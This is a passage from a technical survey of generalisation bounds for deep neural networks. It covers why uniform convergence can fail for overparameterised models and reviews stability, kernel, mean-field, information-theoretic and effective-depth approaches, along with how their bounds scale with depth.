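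The absolute value makes the bound two-sided, so it also limits how much worse a network can do on a sample than on new data. The generalisation gap, R(f) − R̂(f), measures only how much worse the network does on new data. But the proof of the Rademacher bound also works with the two losses swapped, so the bound must be large if either difference is large. Nagarajan and Kolter show that PAC-Bayes bounds have the same problem.

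### A linear classifier that defeats two-sided bounds

In their main example, each input has a signal part and a noise part, and its label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The signal part is 2y·u, where u is a fixed vector of length 1/√n with only a few coordinates. The noise part carries no information about the label and consists of D independent Gaussian numbers, each with variance 32/D, so its squared length is about 32.

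The classifier computes h = w₁·(signal) + w₂·(noise) and predicts the sign of h. Training starts with all weights at zero and adds each example, multiplied by its label y, to the weights. After n examples, w₁ = 2n·u, and w₂ is the sum of the training examples' noise parts, each multiplied by its label.

Suppose D = 1,000n. A prediction is right when y·h is positive.

1. On a new example, the signal contributes 2n·2·|u|² = 4 to y·h. The noise is unrelated to w₂ and contributes a random amount with standard deviation 32·√(n/D), or about 1. An error needs a deviation of about four standard deviations, so the test error is about 0.004%.
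2. On a training example, the signal again contributes 4. But w₂ contains this example's own noise, which contributes its squared length of 32. The total is about 36, give or take 1, so the training error is zero.
3. Now reverse the sign of every noise part in the training set, and keep the signals and labels. On this mirrored set, each example's own noise contributes −32, and y·h is about −28. The classifier gets every mirrored example wrong.

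The mirrored set is as likely as the original because Gaussian noise is symmetric, so discarding unlucky samples cannot remove the problem. With δ = 0.05, a random sample has at most a 0.05 probability of falling outside the chosen collection, and so does its mirror image. For at least about 90% of samples, both are in the collection, and the classifier trained on the original has a tiny expected error but 100% error on the mirror image. A single such pair raises the two-sided bound to at least 0.9999.

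Nagarajan and Kolter prove that, for any δ below 1/4 and a large enough D, the tightest uniform convergence bound is at least 1 − ε, where ε is an upper bound on the test error. A bound that gives each classifier its own value fails in the same way for most training samples.

The standard bound for linear predictors illustrates the failure, because it does not shrink as the sample size n grows. The weight vector has length B = 6√n and the inputs have length r ≈ 5.7, so the complexity bound Br/√n is about 34 at every n. Dividing by a margin of 32 and doubling gives about 2.1.

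Setting w₂ to zero would leave a classifier with few weights and no errors, for which uniform convergence works well, but training does not produce that classifier.

### From the linear example to deep networks

Nagarajan and Kolter found the same effect in a ReLU network with one hidden layer of 100,000 units. The inputs had 1,000 coordinates and lay on two spheres, of radius 1 and 1.1, with one class on each. As n rose from about 4,000 to 65,000, the test error fell as n^(−0.5). To build the counterpart of the mirrored set, they moved every training point to the other sphere and switched its label. The network misclassified all of these points, even though the new set had the same distribution as the training set.

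This example depends on its settings. With an outer radius of 2, the network made no errors on either the test data or the altered set, so the argument no longer applied. The argument also weakens when n is too large relative to the width or the number of input coordinates.

A third example, an infinitely wide network with exponential activations and a fixed hidden layer, has a full proof. The proof requires the number of input coordinates to grow only with the logarithm of n.

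All of these examples are linear or have one hidden layer. They show a failure caused by overparameterisation, not a bound that diverges as L grows. Adding layers does not remove this failure. For instance, we could append any number of frozen layers to the linear classifier without changing its output, since z = ReLU(z) − ReLU(−z). The lower bound of 0.9999 would then hold at every depth. Any two-sided depth-uniform bound on a class that contains these classifiers is therefore nearly vacuous.

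Nagarajan and Kolter conjecture that training a deep network finds a decision boundary that is simple overall but has many tiny fluctuations, whose positions depend on the training set. These fluctuations would seldom affect new examples, but they would make the network perform terribly on some other, equally likely sample.

### Whether a one-sided bound escapes

Bartlett and Long (2020), in *Failures of model-dependent generalization bounds for least-norm interpolation*, object that the mirrored set makes a good classifier look bad, whereas guaranteeing that a trained classifier is good only requires showing that no bad classifier looks good on the training sample. Nagarajan and Kolter acknowledge that their result does not cover purely one-sided bounds, but note that existing proof techniques are hard to make one-sided.

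*Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) goes further and states that no such result is possible in the one-sided case. For the smallest class, this is because R(f) − R̂(f) cannot exceed ε if every classifier in the class has an expected error of at most ε. But this guarantee is circular, because proving that the class contains only good classifiers already requires proving that training returns good ones.

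*Max-Margin Works while Large Margin Fails* (Glasgow, Wei and colleagues, 2022) removes the circularity with one extra assumption, that a bound should hold for several possible distributions. The reason is that the designer of a bound seldom knows the true relation between inputs and labels. Two such distributions are enough to make one-sided bounds fail.

In the linear example, reversing the signal in every training example gives a training set from a second distribution, in which the signal points the opposite way. Training on this set produces a classifier with w₁ = −2n·u and the same w₂ as before. On the original training set, its y·h is about −4 + 32 = 28, so it makes no errors. On new examples from the original distribution, y·h is about −4, give or take 1, so it is almost always wrong. Its generalisation gap is therefore close to 100 percentage points. The class must contain this classifier,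 because training returns it when the second distribution is the true one.

Caps on weight norms cannot separate the two classifiers, because reversing the sign of w₁ changes no norm. Margins help only a little. On the original sample, the bad classifier has a margin of about 28 and the good one has a margin of 36. A bound of the form G/margin has to be close to 1 or more at a margin of 28, so it is still at least about three quarters at 36, although the good classifier's true error is 0.004%. Glasgow and colleagues prove that bounds with any fixed power of the margin have this weakness.

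They also prove that a classifier generalises if its margin is close enough to the largest possible one. This is because such a classifier must contain some of the true signal as well as the memorised noise. The noise has little effect on a new example, so the signal determines the prediction. A classifier with half the largest margin may lack the signal.

The proof extends to a network with one hidden layer and an activation equal to the ReLU raised to a power between 1 and 2. For the ordinary ReLU, the thresholds for generalisation and for the failure of uniform convergence coincide, so the method does not identify a range where the network generalises but uniform convergence fails. Both results also require more input coordinates than training examples. Glasgow and colleagues caution that gradient descent on non-linear networks may not reach a margin close to the maximum.

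### Restricting the class to predictors that fit the data

A different reply keeps uniform convergence but applies it only to predictors with zero training error. The mirrored set is then no longer a counterexample, because a classifier that gets every mirrored example wrong is excluded when that set is the training sample. In *Uniform Convergence of Interpolators*, Koehler, Zhou and colleagues (2021) prove that this approach works for linear regression with Gaussian inputs and noisy labels.

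Let σ² be the variance of the label noise, which is the lowest expected squared loss that any predictor can reach. Let w* be the true weight vector and T the average squared length of an input. If the inputs vary by small amounts in far more than n directions, the argument has two parts:

1. Every predictor that fits the data exactly and has weight norm at most B has an expected loss of at most about B²T/n.
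2. The smallest norm that allows an exact fit is at most about |w*| + σ·√(n/T).

Substituting this norm for B gives an expected loss of at most about (σ + |w*|·√(T/n))². With σ² = |w*|² = 0.5 and T/n = 0.01, the bound is 0.605, compared with the minimum of 0.5. As T/n goes to zero, the bound approaches σ², even though the predictor fits all the noise in its training labels.

The constant in step 1 has to be exact. If the bound were twice as large, it would approach 2σ² and would not imply that the predictor becomes optimal. Earlier techniques gave almost the same formula, but with a large constant and logarithmic factors.

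In the linear classification example, the bad classifier from the reversed signal also fits the training set perfectly, so requiring zero training error does not exclude it. If we rescale both classifiers to a margin of 1, the bad one's weight norm is about 1.3 times the good one's, so a norm cap excludes it only if the cap is within about 30% of the smallest possible norm.

Koehler and colleagues suspect that their bound holds for other data too, but their proof depends heavily on the Gaussian assumption and covers only linear models. Glasgow and colleagues cite work by Yang and others on a random-features model, in which bounds of this type remain loose for the minimum-norm predictor. A corresponding theorem for deep networks would need a measure of size whose constants are nearly exact, but the known norm-based bounds contain factors that grow with L.

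### Comparing the network with a surrogate

Negrea, Dziugaite and Roy (2019), in *In Defense of Uniform Convergence*, apply uniform convergence to a second predictor g, called a surrogate, that behaves much like the trained predictor f. The generalisation gap of f splits into

R(f) − R̂(f) = [R(f) − R(g)] + [R(g) − R̂(g)] + [R̂(g) − R̂(f)].

Only the middle bracket needs uniform convergence. In the linear classification example, a natural surrogate is the same classifier with w₂ set to zero. It makes no errors, so the last bracket is zero, and it has few weights, so uniform convergence easily bounds the middle one. The first bracket is about 0.004%, but we prove this by calculating directly that w₂ hardly affects the classification of new examples, which is most of what needed explaining.

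Negrea and colleagues construct an example in which the surrogate is less obvious. Each input is a string of, say, 100 bits. The classifier is correct on every input except those obtained by flipping every bit of a training input. With 50,000 training examples, its expected error is less than 10⁻²⁵, but it misclassifies the whole set of flipped inputs, so two-sided uniform convergence fails.

The surrogate is built by redrawing the first k bits of each training input at random. It no longer contains the exact locations of the opposites, so no sample of opposites can make it fail. For 100-bit inputs, the resulting bound on the expected gap is 0.71 for k = 20 and 0.0006 for k = 30, so redrawing 30 bits is enough to make the bound small.

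In linear regression, the surrogate used by Negrea and colleagues is the predictor that training would have returned if the labels had been noiseless. Its training loss exceeds that of f by about σ², and this difference does not vanish as n grows. Uniform convergence therefore explains only part of the result, and the rest needs a separate analysis. After Alexander Tsigler found an error in the original proof, they adopted the stricter conditions of an earlier analysis that did not use surrogates.

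If g equals f, the gap left to bound is the original one. If g ignores the training sample, its own gap is zero on average, so the other two brackets account for all of f's average gap. A useful surrogate lies between these extremes, but Negrea and colleagues give no general way to find one for a deep network. If the conjecture about tiny fluctuations is right, removing them from the network would give a good surrogate.

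### Whether weight decay restores the guarantee

Nagarajan and Kolter's argument does not cover training with explicit regularisation, such as weight decay, which penalises large weights. They state that uniform convergence may still work in this case, but consider it less relevant because networks generalise without such regularisation.

In their linear example, weight decay would not help. To reach a margin of 1 on the training set, a classifier that uses only the noise needs a weight norm of about 0.18√n, while one that uses only the signal needs 0.5√n, so penalising the norm favours memorising the noise. The training examples' noise parts are also nearly perpendicular and equally long, so they have almost equal influence on w₂ whether the penalty is weak or strong. Training therefore produces nearly the same classifier up to a scale factor, and that classifier still misclassifies the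 mirrored set.

Glasgow and colleagues observe the same thing in their two settings, where the part that overfits already has the smaller norm. They attribute this to a lack of data. The exemption therefore holds only when the penalty favours the signal, as it would here if the signal were a few times stronger. In their linear setting, the key quantity is the ratio of n times the signal's squared length to the noise's squared length. Their proof that uniform convergence fails applies when this ratio is below 1, and it is 1/8 in Nagarajan and Kolter's example.

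### Bounds that see only the trained model

Bartlett and Long also prove a negative result of their own, which holds whether or not a bound is one-sided. It concerns linear regression with noisy labels, where training returns the smallest-norm predictor that fits the data. They consider any bound, from uniform convergence or any other method, that depends only on this predictor, n and δ, and that does not get much worse when n increases slightly.

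The proof compares two situations. In one, the inputs vary continuously, so a new example never repeats a training input, and the predictor is nearly optimal. In the other, all examples come from a finite list of inputs whose length is a fixed multiple of n, so new examples often repeat a training input whose noisy label the predictor has memorised. Because the old and new labels have independent errors, the expected squared loss on an input that appeared only once in training is 2σ², compared with σ² for the best predictor.

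Bartlett and Long adjust the label noise so that both situations produce the same distribution of trained predictors, after merging repeated inputs and averaging their labels. The bound cannot distinguish the two situations from the predictor, so to be valid in the bad one it must be too large in the good one. There, for most large n, the true excess loss over the best predictor is of order 1/√n, but with probability at least one half the bound stays above a fixed constant.

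Koehler and colleagues answer that their own bound uses the fact that the training error is zero, whereas this theorem covers only bounds that do not. The theorem also concerns the excess over the best possible loss, not the generalisation gap. Their positive result for Gaussian data is therefore compatible with it. The theorem does rule out a bound that is good for all such problems and depends only on n and the size of the trained weights.

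### Recent bounds for overparameterised models

These results do not imply that every uniform bound is vacuous for every overparameterised network. Lei and Xie (2026), in *Towards Initialization-dependent and Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Overparameterized Shallow Neural Networks*, report bounds below 1 for networks with one hidden layer and many more weights than examples. For each hidden unit, they multiply the distance its incoming weights moved during training by the absolute size of its outgoing weights, then add up these products.

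Suppose a network has 10,000 hidden units and one output. Each unit's incoming weights start with length 1, training moves them by 0.01, and its outgoing weight is 0.01. Multiplying each unit's movement by its outgoing weight and summing over the units gives 1, whereas a path norm measured from zero would be about 100. Lei and Xie also prove a lower bound on the complexity of their class that matches the upper bound up to a constant factor, so a sharper analysis of the same class could gain little. Their theorem does not cover deeper networks. A bound below 1 may also fail to fall with n as fast as the test error, as the older bounds did on MNIST.

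*Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025) points to recent generalisation bounds that become tighter as the number of parameters increases. But *How good is PAC-Bayes at explaining generalisation?* (2025) argues that non-vacuous PAC-Bayes bounds for large models often do not show why the models generalise, because these bounds depend only on how well networks drawn from the prior already perform.

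*Architecture independent generalization bounds for overparametrized deep ReLU networks* (2025) gives a bound for strongly overparameterised networks that reach zero training loss. The bound depends only on how closely subsets of the training set can approximate the test set, and not on depth or width. Close approximation is a strong requirement in high dimensions. In Nagarajan and Kolter's linear example, any two inputs are about 8 apart, whether or not they have the same label, while the centres of the two classes are only 4/√n apart. Closeness to the training set therefore gives almost no information about the label, although the trained classifier is almost always right.

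Some theorists have accepted the case against uniform convergence and turned to other methods. *Explaining generalization in deep learning* estimates a network's test performance from unlabelled data. In *On the Generalization Mystery in Deep Learning*, Chatterjee and Zielinski (2022) study how much the trained network changes when one training example is replaced.

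## The case for bounds that follow training

Some theorists respond to counterexamples like those of Nagarajan and Kolter by bounding the gap only for the networks that gradient descent reaches, not for every network the architecture allows. Many of their proofs still use uniform convergence, but on a smaller set. These proofs first show that training keeps the weights in some region, such as near the starting weights, and then bound the Rademacher complexity of the networks in that region.

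A bound that follows training needs information about training. In some cases this information can be obtained from the starting weights, but in others a single run isn't enough to measure it.

### Replacing one training example

Algorithmic stability bounds the generalisation gap without reference to a class of networks. If replacing one training example changes the trained network's loss on any input by at most ε, then the average gap is also at most ε. A training example and a fresh one come from the same distribution, so if we swap them and retrain, they exchange roles. Their average losses can therefore differ only by the effect of the swap.

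Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Generalization Bound of Gradient Flow through Training Trajectory and Data-dependent Kernel*, bound this effect for gradient flow, the limit of gradient descent with very small steps. They assume that the loss, as a function of the weights, has Lipschitz constant G and that its gradient has Lipschitz constant β. After a training time t, replacing one of the n examples moves the weights by at most

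- 2Gt/n if the training loss is convex
- 2G·(e^(βt) − 1)/(βn) if it is not.

Deep networks have non-convex losses, for which the bound grows much faster with t than it does for convex ones. With G = β = 1 and n = 50,000, the bounds at t = 10 are 0.0004 for a convex loss and 0.88 for a non-convex one. At t = 20 they are 0.0008 and about 19,000. The depth L does not appear in either formula, but G and β can both grow with depth, and β is in the exponent of the non-convex bound.

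To avoid relying on the non-convex limit alone, Chen, Wang and colleagues combine stability with Rademacher complexity. Their loss path kernel compares two examples by taking the dot product of their loss gradients at each moment and adding up the results over the whole of training. The final loss on any example equals its starting loss minus its average kernel value with the training examples. If different samples lead to similar kernels, training can reach only a small class of loss functions. The leading term of the bound then has the classical form for kernel methods,

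(2B/n)·√( K(z₁, z₁) + … + K(zₙ, zₙ) ),

where B² is the amount by which the training loss fell, and K(zᵢ, zᵢ) is the squared gradient of example i's loss, accumulated over training. If B is 1 and the accumulated value averages 500 per example, the term is 0.2 at n = 50,000.

Depth affects this term only through the gradients, which one has to record during training. The term tracked the measured gap well for an 18-layer residual network (ResNet-18) trained on CIFAR-10, but a test at one depth cannot show how the term changes with L. When the loss is non-convex, the lemmas that compare kernels from different samples still contain a factor exponential in training time.

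These stability results need a smooth loss, and a ReLU network's loss has kinks. Wang and Ma (2022), in *Generalization Error Bounds for Deep Neural Networks Trained by SGD*, assume only that the network's outputs are bounded. Scaling one layer of a ReLU network scales the output by the same factor, so under the squared loss the growth of each layer's squared norm depends only on the outputs and labels. Adding up that growth over training gives a quantity CL, which is smaller when the loss falls faster. Every layer's squared norm then ends at about κ² + CL or less, where κ² is its approximate starting value. The bound on the gap is of order

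(κ² + CL)^(L/2) / √n,

times a constant that depends on L and the input dimension. If κ² + CL is 2, the numerator is 32 at 10 layers and about 10¹⁵ at 100.

Wang and Ma report non-vacuous values in their experiments, but they start each layer with a squared norm of order 1, whatever its width. A common scheme for ReLU networks gives each weight a variance of 2/H, so a layer with 100 inputs and 100 units starts with a squared norm of about 200. With ten such layers, the numerator would be at least 3 × 10¹¹.

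### Gradient descent near its starting weights

In *Optimal Rates for Generalization of Gradient Descent for Deep ReLU Classification*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) replace exponential growth in L with a power of L. They study plain ReLU networks with H units per layer that sort unit-length inputs into two classes, labelled +1 and −1. The starting weights are Gaussian, and the loss is log(1 + e^(−y·f)), where f is the network's output and y is the label.

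When the weights move only a little from their starting values, the network's output changes almost linearly, and the gradient at the starting weights acts as a fixed list of features for each input. The dot product of two inputs' lists is the neural tangent kernel (NTK), a standard tool for very wide networks. Li and colleagues' main assumption is that these features separate the classes with margin γ, which means that moving the weights along some unit vector increases y·f at a rate of at least γ for every training example.

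The proof then runs as follows, for T steps of gradient descent.

1. Moving the starting weights a distance of 2·log T/γ in that direction gives a reference network with a training loss of at most 1/T.
2. Because the output is almost linear in the weights, the loss is almost convex. Each step reduces the squared distance to the reference network by the step size times the current loss, apart from a small allowance for the reference network's own loss. All the networks that training passes through therefore stay within a distance of order 1/γ of the reference, ignoring logarithms.
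3. Uniform convergence covers all networks in a slightly larger ball around the reference. For a smooth loss that is already small on the training set, the gap is of the order of the squared Rademacher complexity, so it shrinks as 1/n instead of 1/√n.

Step 3 depends on the activation pattern, the record of which ReLU units are on for a given input. With a fixed pattern, the network multiplies the input by a series of matrices. Near the starting weights, few units in a wide layer switch on or off, so the changes in the pattern form matrices with few non-zero entries. Li and colleagues bound products of these sparse matrices to obtain a complexity with no explicit factor of L beyond the size of the ball.

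Depth returns through the largest loss that any network in the ball can have. Earlier proofs followed a change in the weights from layer to layer and multiplied by a constant C each time, which gives C^L. Li and colleagues instead control the change on a finite grid of inputs. The grid has to be so fine that its size is exponential in L, but only the logarithm of its size affects the required width. They find that the output changes by at most about L² times the distance the weights move. Squaring this gives L⁴, and the reference network's own largest loss adds L² to the squared radius of the ball. The final bound on the expected loss, averaged over all training steps, is of order

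L⁶/(nγ²),

ignoring logarithms. Since the training loss is never negative, this also bounds the average gap.

The rate L⁶/(nγ²) is optimal in n and γ, but not necessarily in L. With γ = 1 and n = 50,000, it exceeds 1 for networks with seven or more layers. An earlier bound for the same problem is of order L^(3/2)/(γ√n) for very wide networks. With ten layers and γ = 1, the new bound is smaller than the earlier one only when n exceeds a billion. The new bound improves greatly on a stability bound by Taheri and colleagues, which has the same dependence on n and γ but grows exponentially with L and requires smooth activations.

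The theorem also requires a width of order n³L¹⁶d/γ⁸, where d is the number of input coordinates. For ten layers and CIFAR-10, that is about 10³³ units per layer even with γ = 1. The paper's experiments use two-layer networks, so they do not test the factor L⁶. But one can calculate γ from the training set and the starting weights, without training the network.

### Residual networks of infinite depth and width

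Networks that stay this close to their starting weights hardly change their features. In *Generalization of Scaled Deep ResNets in the Mean-Field Regime*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024) aim for a setting where features can change. Each of their residual layers adds α/L times an average over many small units, and the output is β times another such average. They let both depth and width go to infinity, whereas the neural ODEs discussed earlier have a fixed width.

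When a layer has infinitely many units, a probability distribution replaces the list of weights and describes how common each setting of a unit's weights is. Training moves each unit's weights down the slope of the training loss, so the distribution flows like a fluid, following a partial differential equation.

Let e be the list of the n training errors, meaning prediction minus label. Chen, Liu and colleagues show that the training loss falls at the rate

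(β²/n²)·eᵀ(α²G₁ + G₂)e.

G₁ and G₂ are Gram matrices, n × n tables of dot products between the gradients at each pair of training examples. G₁ covers the residual layers and G₂ the output layer. If the smallest eigenvalue of G₂ stays above a positive constant, the loss falls to zero exponentially fast.

At the start of training, G₁ is zero because the output weights average to zero and pass no gradient back to the residual layers. The proof therefore relies on G₂ alone. The smallest eigenvalue of G₂ starts above a constant that depends on the input dimension, and it stays above half its starting value as long as no distribution moves further than order 1/n. A large β ensures this because β multiplies the output, so the weights can fit the labels while moving less.

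The last step measures movement by KL divergence. The class of all networks whose distributions lie within a small KL divergence q of the starting ones has a complexity of order β·√(q/n). The general limit on this movement, of order n²/β², would give a useless complexity of order √n. The theorem on new examples also assumes that some network of the same kind generates the true labels. If training can fit such labels with a KL divergence of order 1/β², the factor β cancels and the complexity is of order 1/√n, which is the theorem's rate.

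The bound holds at infinite depth and so does not depend on L, but the residual layers contribute little to it. The lower bound on the eigenvalue comes entirely from the output layer, and without the residual part the model is an ordinary two-layer network. The factor β must also grow with n, whereas it is 1 in the classical mean-field analysis. Chen, Liu and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot yet cover cases in which the distribution moves far from its starting point.

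The bound assumes that any two distinct inputs differ in direction by at least some fixed angle. Only finitely many directions in a space of fixed dimension can satisfy this, so the assumption excludes data that vary continuously. Using the bound would also require knowing the values of its unspecified constants and how the true labels arise.

### When the kernel forgets the data

A bound that follows training does not guarantee a small gap at large depth. *Disentangling Trainability and Generalization in Deep Neural Networks* (Xiao, Pennington and Schoenholz, 2020) takes the width of plain networks to infinity first and then increases the depth L. In this limit the neural tangent kernel (NTK) stays constant during training, so it determines both how fast the network learns and what it predicts on new inputs. As L grows, the kernel loses its dependence on the data.

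How this happens depends on χ, a number set by the scale of the random starting weights and biases. If two inputs are almost the same, each layer multiplies the squared distance between them by about χ. In the ordered phase, χ is below 1 and all inputs drift together, while in the chaotic phase, χ is above 1 and even similar inputs drift apart.

A simple kernel shows both effects. Let the similarity of two inputs at distance D be exp(−D²/h), where h depends on the depth L. If h = 2^L, the similarity at D = 1 is 0.999 for L = 10, and as L grows, all inputs soon look identical. If h = 1/L, the similarity at the same distance and depth is 0.00005, and as L grows, each input soon resembles only itself.

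| Phase | Training as L grows | Average prediction on new inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Ordered, χ < 1 | Time needed grows exponentially | Still depends on the data |
| Critical, χ = 1 | Time needed levels off | Shrinks as 1/L |
| Chaotic, χ > 1 | Becomes easy | Shrinks exponentially |

Training time depends on the condition number, the ratio of the kernel's largest eigenvalue to its smallest. In the ordered phase, the condition number is of order n/(L·χ^L). With χ = 0.8 and n = 1,000, it is about 1.4 million at 50 layers and 50 billion at 100. A very deep network therefore learns almost nothing in any practical time. Its training and test errors both stay near chance, so its gap is close to zero, as with the classifier that always answers "cat". If training could run long enough, the network could still generalise.

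In the chaotic phase the condition number approaches 1 and the network fits its training set easily. But a new input resembles none of the training inputs, so the average prediction tends to zero. Xiao and colleagues compare such networks to hash functions, which scatter similar inputs at random. They confirmed this by training convolutional networks of finite width, across a grid of depths and weight scales, on 1,000 CIFAR-10 photographs. Deep in the chaotic phase, every network reached 100% training accuracy and about 10% test accuracy.

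This gap is about 90 percentage points, the same as in the experiment with random labels, even though these photographs had their true labels. A useful depth-uniform bound therefore cannot hold for gradient descent in general. It must exclude the chaotic phase through a condition on the starting weights or on what training produces.

On the critical line between the two phases, the condition number approaches (n + 2)/2 and predictions shrink only as 1/L. A smaller output can still give the right class, and Xiao and colleagues suggest that this slow decay explains why critically initialised networks with thousands of layers can generalise.

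Li and colleagues study critically initialised ReLU networks, so this limit also affects the networks' margin γ. For such networks the condition number approaches (n + 3)/3, so the kernel value for two different inputs approaches a quarter of the value for an input with itself, which grows in proportion to L. With equally many labels of each sign, the largest margin that this kernel allows is of order √(L/n), however the labels are assigned. Substituting this for γ turns L⁶/(nγ²) into a multiple of L⁵, which more data does not reduce. The assumption of a fixed γ at every depth therefore fails in this limit.

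This theory is easy to apply because one can calculate χ and the limiting kernel before training. But Xiao and colleagues warn that it does not cover networks that are too narrow or are trained with a large learning rate.

### Information in each layer

Other bounds depend on what the layers of a trained network have learned. In *Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks*, He, Yu and Goldfeld (2024) start from a known bound based on mutual information, which measures how much information the trained weights contain about each training example. If the weights contain little, the network cannot have memorised much, and the average gap is small.

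Their theorem gives one such bound for every layer l. It adds two quantities:

- how much the weights after layer l reveal about the example's representation at layer l
- how far the distribution of training representations at layer l is from that of new ones, measured by KL divergence.

The bound never increases from one layer to the next, because processing data cannot add information about where it came from. This compares layers within a single network, so it does not imply that adding layers reduces the gap. If no layer merges different inputs, the bounds for all layers are equal.

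He and colleagues calculate the bounds exactly for deep linear networks that separate two Gaussian clusters, followed by a tanh. The bound at layer l is

2·√( r_l·(log(n/(n − 1)) − 1/n) + d/n ),

where r_l is the average rank of the product of the first l weight matrices. The last layer has a single output, so its rank is 1 at any depth and the tightest bound does not change with L. The reduction across layers is also tiny. With d = 100 and n = 10,000, the bound falls from 0.200005 at the input to 0.20000005 at the output, because the term d/n outweighs everything else.

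They also derive a bound that uses the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far the training representations would have to move to match those of new data. This distance can rise and fall from layer to layer, so a middle layer, which they call the generalisation funnel, may give the best bound. In a ten-layer example, the funnel was at layer 3, 5 or 7, depending on how training distributed the scaling among the weight matrices.

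Random noise makes the information shrink strictly at every layer. Dropout, for example, sets each unit to zero with some probability p, so a layer of H units multiplies part of the bound by 1 − p^H. With p = 0.5 and two units per layer, ten layers reduce that part to 6% of its original size. With 100 units per layer, halving it would take about 10³⁰ layers, because information disappears only if all 100 units drop out at once. Another part of the bound, the information that the weights contain about the labels, does not shrink. In their examples, He and colleagues find that deeper, narrower networks generalise better, but they leave open how broadly this applies.

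Computing these bounds requires the joint distribution of the training examples and the trained weights. A single trained network is only one draw from it, and estimating the mutual information of millions of weights from repeated runs is not feasible. The Gaussian example avoids the problem because its training rule has a simple formula.

### Effective depth

If the last layers of a deep network add little, the relevant depth may be smaller than L. *On the Implicit Bias Towards Depth Minimization in Deep Neural Networks* (Galanti, Galanti and Ben-Shaul, 2022) measures this depth with a classifier that assigns each example to the class whose average representation at a given layer is nearest. The effective depth is the first layer at which this classifier misclassifies at most a small fraction of the training set, such as 0.5%.

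In experiments, the effective depth barely changed with L once a network was deep enough. In convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10 with eight or more hidden layers, the rule was almost perfectly accurate on the training set from the eighth layer onwards. Corrupted labels increase the effective depth. With an allowed error of 1%, the effective depth of a ten-layer network on MNIST was 5 with the true labels and 10 when 2% of the labels were random.

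These observations lead to a bound on the test error. We split the labelled data into two halves, train a network on the first, and guess that its error rate on the second is p. We then change a random fraction p of the labels in the second half and ask how deep a network must be to fit both the first half and the relabelled second half.

Suppose the trained network gets more than a fraction p of the second half wrong, with its mistakes spread at random. It then fits the first half together with a version of the second half in which more than a fraction p of the labels are wrong. This should take at least as much depth as fitting the data when a fraction p are wrong. If the network's effective depth is smaller than that, this is a contradiction, so its error is probably at most about p. The bound on the error is roughly p plus the probability that the network's effective depth is at least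 the depth needed for a fraction p.

| Dataset | Layers | Test error | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 10, 12, 15 | 0.007 to 0.008 | 0.1 at each depth |
| Fashion MNIST | 10, 12, 15 | 0.10 | 0.2 at each depth |
| CIFAR-10 | 16, 18, 20 | 0.26 to 0.27 | 0.66, 0.66, 0.53 |

For the same CIFAR-10 networks, the bound of Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky rose from about 10⁷ at 16 layers to 10¹⁰ at 20. The new bound is non-vacuous and does not grow with depth, but it is sensitive to the guess. On MNIST, the bound was 1.05 with p = 0.05 and 0.1 with p = 0.1.

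The proof assumes that each run makes the same number of mistakes, spread evenly over the examples and the wrong classes. Galanti and colleagues concede that this may not hold in practice. The bound also depends on the smallest depth at which some choice of weights fits the corrupted labels. A successful training run shows that a depth is sufficient, but a failed run does not rule it out, so an estimate based on training can be too high, which makes the bound too low.

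It is simpler to use the same data to estimate the test error directly, by measuring the network's error rate on the second half, whose labelled examples it has not seen. By Hoeffding's inequality, 25,000 examples make this estimate accurate to within about one percentage point. Effective depth is therefore more useful as a possible explanation of why extra layers do no harm than as a way to certify a network.

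Effective depth is consistent with a result on classical complexity. *On Generalization Bounds for Neural Networks with Low Rank Layers* (2024) shows that intermediate layers essentially drop out of a rank-based bound when their representations have collapsed to one point per class. The bound still contains a factor C^L, which the paper conjectures is an artefact of the proof. But collapse alone is not evidence of a small generalisation gap, because Galanti and colleagues find that the second-to-last layer separates the training classes even when the labels are random.

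### The size of the last layer

Ariosto, Pacelli and colleagues (2022), in *Universal mean field upper bound for the generalisation gap*, propose an estimate in which depth plays no part. They consider regression with the squared loss and divide the gap by the loss of a model that always predicts zero. If the last layer has N weights, they estimate that this normalised gap is at most

2N/n

when n and N are large and N is much smaller than n. For N = 512 and n = 50,000, that is about 0.02.

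The estimate treats the network as a linear regression on the N features that the earlier layers compute. If the best possible fit with those features has an expected loss of s, fitting N weights to n examples lowers the training loss to about s·(1 − N/n) and raises the expected loss to about s·(1 + N/n). The gap is therefore about 2sN/n. Since s cannot exceed the loss of always predicting zero, the normalised gap is at most 2N/n. Ariosto and colleagues derive this with the replica method from statistical physics, which is not fully rigorous, and test it on networks from small ones to deep convolutional ones. In his thesis, *Statistical Physics of Deep Neural Networks* (2024), Ariosto stresses that the result depends on the size of the last layer and not on the total number of weights.

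The estimate can be computed from N and n alone, but its derivation assumes that the earlier layers are fixed before the training set is drawn. In a fully trained network, those layers depend on the same examples and could act like the lookup table described earlier. If they memorise the training labels and output zero for every other input, a single feature can reach zero training loss. The normalised gap is then close to 1 if inputs almost never repeat, although 2N/n is only 0.00004 for N = 1 and n = 50,000.

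## Whether real deep networks meet the conditions of the bounds

The depth-uniform bounds for residual networks assume that the step size is of order 1/L and that the weights stay below a fixed limit as L grows. Marion's bound also requires neighbouring layers to have similar weights, while the bounds for plain networks require a small norm product. The original residual networks use a step size of 1, as do standard transformers, the architecture of most language models, so neither meets the 1/L condition as stated.

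### The worst case and the typical case

Suppose each layer's correction, before it is multiplied by the step size s, is as long as the layer's input. In the worst case, every correction points in the same direction as the input, so each layer multiplies the length by 1 + s. If the corrections point in random directions, each layer multiplies the squared length by only 1 + s² on average. The table gives the total growth in length, using the root mean square for the random case.

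| Step size | Worst case, L = 100 | Worst case, L = 1,000 | Random, L = 100 | Random, L = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/L | 2.70 | 2.72 | 1.005 | 1.0005 |
| 1/√L | 13,800 | 3 × 10¹³ | 1.64 | 1.65 |
| 1 | 1.3 × 10³⁰ | 1.1 × 10³⁰¹ | 1.1 × 10¹⁵ | 3.3 × 10¹⁵⁰ |

The difference comes from the last term in the squared length of the new state,

|h|² + s²·|correction|² + 2s·(h · correction).

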